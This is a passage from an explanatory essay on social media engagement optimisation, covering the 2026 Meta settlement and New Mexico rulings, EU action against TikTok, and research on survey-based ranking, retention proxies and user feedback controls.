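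The states' case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August and might have established what Meta knew. Fortune reports that the states allege Meta's internal research had linked Instagram use to depression, anxiety and body-image concerns among young people, while the company played down the risks in public. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states' lawyer told the jury Meta had put profits ahead of safety, and that Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry.

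The jury never ruled on any of it. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, admitting no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The four states in the trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute. A company facing a claim that large might settle even if its documents were not damning. Personal-injury and school-district cases remain open, according to PPC Land, so more evidence could still come out.

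In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay 567 million dollars for treatment and prevention programmes, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. He found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Meta, which had already incurred 375 million dollars in penalties in the same case, said it would appeal.

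A much larger New Mexico ruling, for 25 billion dollars, followed in October, but it has less to do with engagement. It punishes Meta for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, among other things (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

The European Union can act on platform design without waiting for an injured user to sue. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. The European Commission opened cases against TikTok and Meta in 2024 that covered addictive design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law, which TikTok disputed. Companies can reply to a preliminary finding, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover only after a final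 decision.

The Commission's reasoning is relevant to the measurement explanation. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Any large app already logs this data. A company can't use it to identify which minutes a teenager regrets, but it can see whether many of its 14-year-old users are on the app at 3 a.m., even without a theory of wellbeing.

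### Objections to the verdicts

Critics of the verdicts have a serious scientific argument. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has no entry for social media addiction. In 2023 a US National Academies committee reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media causes population-level changes in adolescent health. Social media could still have harmed the plaintiff in Los Angeles, since the average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. The New Mexico judge's finding is harder to reconcile with the review because it concerns young people across the whole state.

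The word "addiction" also covers very different things. The phone experiment's definition includes common and mostly mild problems, whereas a jury may be thinking of something closer to drug dependence. The dispute matters more for damages than for deciding what companies were aiming at, because a company can try to increase the time users spend whether or not they meet a clinical definition.

The legal objection is that ranking is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper's choice of front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they select and order posts by their own standards. The majority left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A platform that defends its ranking as editorial judgement therefore has to say that the order reflects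 its own choices, which is hard to reconcile with the common defence that the algorithm just gives people what they want.

The New Mexico judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms because they might conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Jackson reports similar worries that the terms of the states' settlement might not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had imposed them, though Meta could agree to them voluntarily.

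### Limits that depend on rivals

The settlement's limits on use depend partly on Meta's competitors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Users under 18 can also choose a feed without personalised recommendations. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

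If one hour is better for teenagers than two, it is better whatever TikTok does. The condition makes commercial sense, because a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open another app, and the adults in the phone experiment did replace some of their limited time this way. A more generous reading is that a limit on one app does little for a teenager's sleep if she spends the same hour on another. Fortune describes the settlement as partly a move to box in TikTok and YouTube, which fits both readings.

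Spread over ten years, the 17 billion dollars in payments comes to only about 0.7% of Meta's revenue at its second-quarter pace. The time limits could affect its decisions more, because they take away minutes that a better ranking would otherwise have filled.

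## What happens when platforms optimise for satisfaction instead?

Some companies have tried to recommend things that users are glad to have seen. Logs don't record whether users are glad, so each method replaces one proxy with another, such as a survey answer, a return visit two months later or a press of a rarely used button. Engagement may fall at first, and a company will usually want better retention to make up for the loss. Creators and users may also learn to game the new signal, as creators did with clicks.

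### Surveying a few people and predicting for everyone

The most direct method is to survey a small random sample of viewers about a video, train a model on their answers, and use it to predict how everyone else would have answered. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between. On an ordinary five-point scale, most people choose four or five, so their answers give a model little information about which videos they liked most.

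Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys to rank short videos. Every day, Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no, then train a small extra model to predict them from the main ranking model's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour. Videos likely to get a yes receive a modest boost in the ranking score, and those unlikely to get one move down.

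Facebook had previously inferred interests from rules of thumb, and viewers agreed that a video matched their interests in only 48.3% of the cases where those rules predicted a match. The new model raised that to 63.2%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings became 5.4% more common and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Better ratings are expected from a system optimised for them, but the rise in engagement shows that ranking by stated interest need not reduce use. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

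These predictions are fairly weak for any single video. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variance. The winning Netflix Prize blend explained 43%, though for films that customers had chosen to rate. A weak prediction can still help when the system has many videos to choose from. If it picks a video whose prediction is two standard deviations above average, the expected answer is 0.4 standard deviations above average. Assuming predictions and answers follow bell curves, that video has about a 61% chance of getting a better answer than a randomly chosen video.

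### Who answers the survey

Surveys bring back explicit feedback, but as with star ratings, people choose whether to answer, and their answers are noisy. Random sampling removes part of the selection problem because the platform chooses which videos to ask about and can include ones people skipped, whereas Netflix's customers chose which films to rate. Some selection remains because people can still ignore the survey.

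Suppose TikTok shows a survey to 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 casual users. Of the enthusiasts, 10% answer, and 80 of those 100 people like the video. Only 2% of the casual users answer, and eight of those 20 like it. The raw result is 88 out of 120, or 73%. The weighting that corrects clicks for position also works here, with an enthusiast's answer counting as 1/0.1, or 10, and a casual user's as 1/0.02, or 50:

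$$\frac{80 \times 10 + 8 \times 50}{100 \times 10 + 20 \times 50} = 60\%$$

This is the average of the two groups' rates, 80% and 40%, and so the better estimate for all 2,000 people.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, use this correction at TikTok. One model predicts who will answer a survey, mostly from how often each user has answered before, and its predictions set the weights for training the survey model. The correction helped most where answers were scarce. In the quarter of cases where people were least likely to answer, the chance that the survey model gave a disliked video a higher "dislike" score than another video rose from 71% to about 86%. The predicted answers then join predicted likes and follows in the weighted sum that ranks the feed. After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. In a long-term test, one improvement to the survey model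 raised retention by just 0.01%.

The weights correct the balance between groups but not bias within a group. If casual users mostly reply when a video has delighted or appalled them, their eight likes and 12 other answers don't represent the 980 who ignored the question. LaunchCast's listeners similarly rated songs they loved far more often than songs they felt neutral about. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random, perhaps to get back to the videos.

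Creators can't easily flood a survey with favourable responses, because the platform decides who receives it. They can still encourage whatever behaviour the prediction model treats as a sign of a good answer. The company can also influence the results through its choice of question, since people may answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies demoting content they already wanted to demote.

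### Which question predicts a return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions on a large social media platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They first used the previous 28 days of a user's behaviour, along with other data, to predict whether the user would return to watch videos the next day. They then added the user's answer to one of the survey questions.

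| Answer added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |

Only the first question significantly improved the prediction of retention. It is also the least direct measure of benefit, because somebody who can't stop scrolling might truthfully answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question comes closer to measuring what users think of the experience, but their answers added nothing to the prediction. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention may therefore reject the one that better measures whether people are glad they watched.

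The result for the interest question is somewhat at odds with that from Facebook Reels, where using a similar question reportedly improved retention. Both findings could be right, because a person's answer about one clip may not predict much about whether they return the next day, while a ranking that matches interests slightly better across hundreds of clips could gradually bring people back more often.

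Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to the "likely to return" question to adjust the live ranking. A video gets a boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 and loses points if it is below 0.38, with a larger penalty the lower it falls. Videos in between keep their ordinary score. Over 14 days, "not interested" presses fell by 2.6%, skips fell by 0.19%, and sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026). Likes also rose, so the change didn't obviously reduce engagement. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking helps retention. This test provides some, but the gain in sessions is barely distinguishable from zero, and nobody knows whether it lasted beyond two weeks.

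Liking individual videos more doesn't necessarily make people more satisfied with the service. Two platforms at the 2024 workshop said they asked users about overall satisfaction, and both found most ranking changes affected it too little to detect. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in their general wellbeing.

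### Standing in for retention

A company could instead train its ranking on whether people stay. This is hard for Netflix because a member may see several thousand recommendations in a month, play 30 titles and renew once. The renewal comes weeks later and gives the same label to every recommendation, including those the member ignored. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023), which covers podcast recommendations at Spotify, lists this kind of attribution problem among the usual obstacles to long-term optimisation.

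Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call it impractical to optimise for retention alone. Netflix uses a proxy reward, a formula that scores each recommendation by what the member did with it. An invented version might be

$$r = \text{play} + 3 \times \text{finish} + 5 \times \text{thumbs-up}$$

where each term is 1 if the member did it and 0 if not. A film that she finishes without giving it a thumb scores 4.

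A member who started a ten-hour series last night hasn't had time to finish it. If the engineers waited several weeks to find out whether she does, the ranking model would go out of date, especially on new titles, so another model predicts the missing feedback. If it gives her a 40% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up, the series scores 1 + 1.2 + 0.5, or 2.7, for now. The estimate improves as she watches more. Pan and his co-authors concede that these predictions still come from early behaviour, but engineers find it easier to reason about a thumbs-up than about a complicated formula for short-term viewing.

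Engineers choose the reward formula by trial and error. They propose a new reward, train a ranking model on it and run an A/B test. If a model earns a higher reward but does no better in the test, Netflix takes that as a sign that the reward needs changing. Li and colleagues use rewards of this kind to set the training weights for Netflix's newer ranker. They warn that without such rewards, the ranker might favour binge-watching over discovery.

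Weights learned from ordinary records can mislead. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be members in six months, so long viewing will seem to cause retention even if it doesn't. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that experts from 15 platforms mostly preferred to learn the relationship from past experiments, which assign versions to users at random. Few companies have run enough long experiments to do so. Netflix has, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how data from 123 of its old A/B tests helped to justify a new short-term metric, which the company had since calculated for 257 more tests.

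The simplest stand-in for a long-term measure is often the same measure taken early. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of Netflix data to predict effects on day 63. The statistical conclusions matched those from the 63-day data about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how useful the early measure is, because most changes to a mature product do very little and two measures can easily agree about those. Suppose ten changes out of 100 really work. A two-week measure that detects seven of them and wrongly approves two others still agrees with the long test 95 times. In the Netflix tests, the early measure identified between 65% and 79% of the changes that the company would have launched based on the 63-day results.

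Early measures work less well when effects build up slowly. On social media, a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size, according to Sigerson and colleagues. If the remaining gap keeps halving at that rate, a one-week test will show about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test of a system that ranked shows by an estimate of how well each would hold people over 60 days, and updated the estimate as partial data came in. Compared with the old ranking, people discovered slightly fewer shows in the short term, but for the same number of recommendations they were active on 7% more days over the 60 days and spent over 10% more minutes with the shows. The gain in retention more than made up for the early loss. However, these long-term measures still count use, so a show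 that people followed compulsively would score well on all of them.

### One trusted signal

A platform can choose one user action whose meaning it trusts and use it to interpret the others, instead of asking everyone for an opinion. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed such a method at Twitter and applied it to notifications about posts. Their trusted action, or anchor, was pressing "see less often". They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

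The assumption gives a way to infer value from other behaviour. Everyone who presses the button belongs to the group that did not value the notification, so for any behaviour, such as a click,

$$P(\text{not valued} \mid \text{click}) = \frac{P(\text{press} \mid \text{click})}{P(\text{press} \mid \text{click, not valued})}$$

Suppose that 0.7% of people who click on a notification press the button, and that 1% of everyone who doesn't value a notification presses it. Dividing 0.7% by 1% suggests that 70% of clicks come from people who didn't value the notification. But people often click to find out what a notification is about, and they are more willing to reject it afterwards. If 2% of the people who click and don't value the notification press the button, only 35% of clicks come from people who didn't value it.

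The real model changed by about as much. Without the link between clicking and pressing, it gave a clicked notification a 32% chance of being valuable to the user, and with the link, 65%. Watching a video raised the chance to 77%, following a link to 84%, and replying to 93%. The model also learned combinations that a weighted sum can't express. If a user opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then stayed on Twitter for a long time, the chance that she valued it was 91%. A long stay meant much less if she was already in the app when she clicked, and the chance was then 64%.

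The denominator is hard to estimate because nobody observes which users did not value something. Milli and her co-authors estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones an algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this step a heuristic for rough estimates, and different assumptions would give different results.

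The 93% for replies also looks too high given later evidence that X users often reply to posts that clash with their values. Users who enjoy being angry, or who are too absorbed in an argument to press "see less often", never send the trusted signal, so the method counts their replies as approval. Organised users could distort the estimates in the opposite direction by pressing "see less often" on their opponents' posts.

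Milli and colleagues report no engagement results because, they argue, a measure meant to differ from engagement shouldn't be judged by whether it raises engagement. That is consistent, but it leaves open how much engagement a platform might lose by using the method and whether users would prefer its choices. They suggest checking the method's estimates against surveys about what people value, which would be a good test of the reply figure.

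### Watching things one doesn't want

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2024; presented at the CHI conference in 2026) uses the term "tolerance" for the ordinary experience of opening a video that looks promising, watching for a while and realising that it isn't worth it.

In their surveys, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59% felt frustrated or that they had wasted time when something they had looked at for a while turned out to be uninteresting. About 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening. Those answers are weak evidence about behaviour, since people can easily say they would leave without doing so. The researchers also recruited mainly through a website for Chinese software developers.

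The field test is more informative. It ran on one list of recommendations in a Chinese video app with tens of millions of users. Previously, every click had counted as a positive example in training. In the test, a click counted fully only if the viewer watched a larger percentage of the video than her average. In two groups, the other clicks counted as negative examples, the same as no click. In the other two, they counted as weak positives, with less weight the further the percentage fell below her average. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for seven days.

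| Treatment of short viewings | Users returning the next day | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak positive, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak positive, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

In three of the four groups, people spent less time and came back more often, as one would hope if the system had removed viewing that nobody wanted. The daily results are very noisy, ranging from −1.82% to +2.70% in group 3 alone. Retention was higher than in the control group on 21 of the 28 days, so the overall gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

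Fewer disappointments may not be the whole explanation. People usually watch a smaller percentage of a long video than of a short one, so the new rule favours short videos, and that alone could reduce time spent. The rule would also wrongly count the cyclist as dissatisfied when she leaves a repair video after fixing her brake. Creators could exploit the rule by shortening their videos, as some did on YouTube in 2012. Zou and colleagues didn't ask the app's users whether they felt less regret, so the test shows a better trade-off between time spent and return visits but doesn't directly show greater satisfaction.

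### Quality scores and slow recoveries

Quality scores measure an item independently of who is viewing it. Paid raters may score it for informativeness, or a model may estimate how likely it is to be spam or clickbait. Staff at the 2024 workshop generally thought that using many kinds of quality score in ranking raised long-term retention, even though higher quality often meant lower predicted engagement.

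A Facebook experiment shows how long the benefit can take to appear. The company removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The terms with the largest effects were those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than everyone else.

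Facebook saw a similar reversal when it began sending people only the notifications it judged relevant. Time spent fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the control group. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell, then recovered within three months.

A platform that gives up engagement for its users' sake may not get it back, as the platforms in these cases did. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement among the experts that effects rarely change direction between the short run and the long run, and that published reversals seem more common than they are because they make better stories. Changes to content quality are one of the few exceptions. A company that turns off autoplay and loses 2% of viewing should probably expect some of that loss to last, and would need a reason other than long-run engagement to do it.

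Quality scores are an imperfect measure of satisfaction because they substitute the company's judgement for the viewer's. Some can also be gamed. A publisher who knows that originality raises the score can disguise copied posts. A score that rewards approval from people who usually disagree is harder to fake, because a group of like-minded supporters can't provide that approval on their own. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those popular with one side.

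### Controls that few people use

Platforms also let users correct the ranking, with buttons such as "see less like this" and settings that block a topic. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use these controls, apart from following accounts. One platform at the workshop reported that making a control more visible can increase its use as much as tenfold. Defaults matter even more. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

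Negative feedback buttons provide useful training data even when people rarely press them. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet adding a model that predicted clicks on the small "X" on a post raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Feedback from some users improves the feed for those who never give any, which partly makes up for the low take-up.

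Users who tell a platform what they don't want to see can be disappointed by the result. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested TikTok's feed with accounts that the researchers controlled. "Not interested" was the most effective explicit way to stop unwanted videos, but TikTok had made it hard to find. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* reports that the effect was also temporary, and the unwanted videos gradually came back unless the user kept giving the same feedback. A system that gives most weight to recent behaviour would do this even if nobody intended it.

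Controls are the easiest of these signals to game, because anyone can press them at any time. A 2019 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that some Twitter users reported and dismissed posts to help their own accounts or causes. Some platforms respond by capping how much one person's presses count, or by giving each user a trust score based on past reports. These safeguards matter mainly when a press affects what other people see. A user has little reason to misuse a control that changes only her own feed, so the platform can trust her input.
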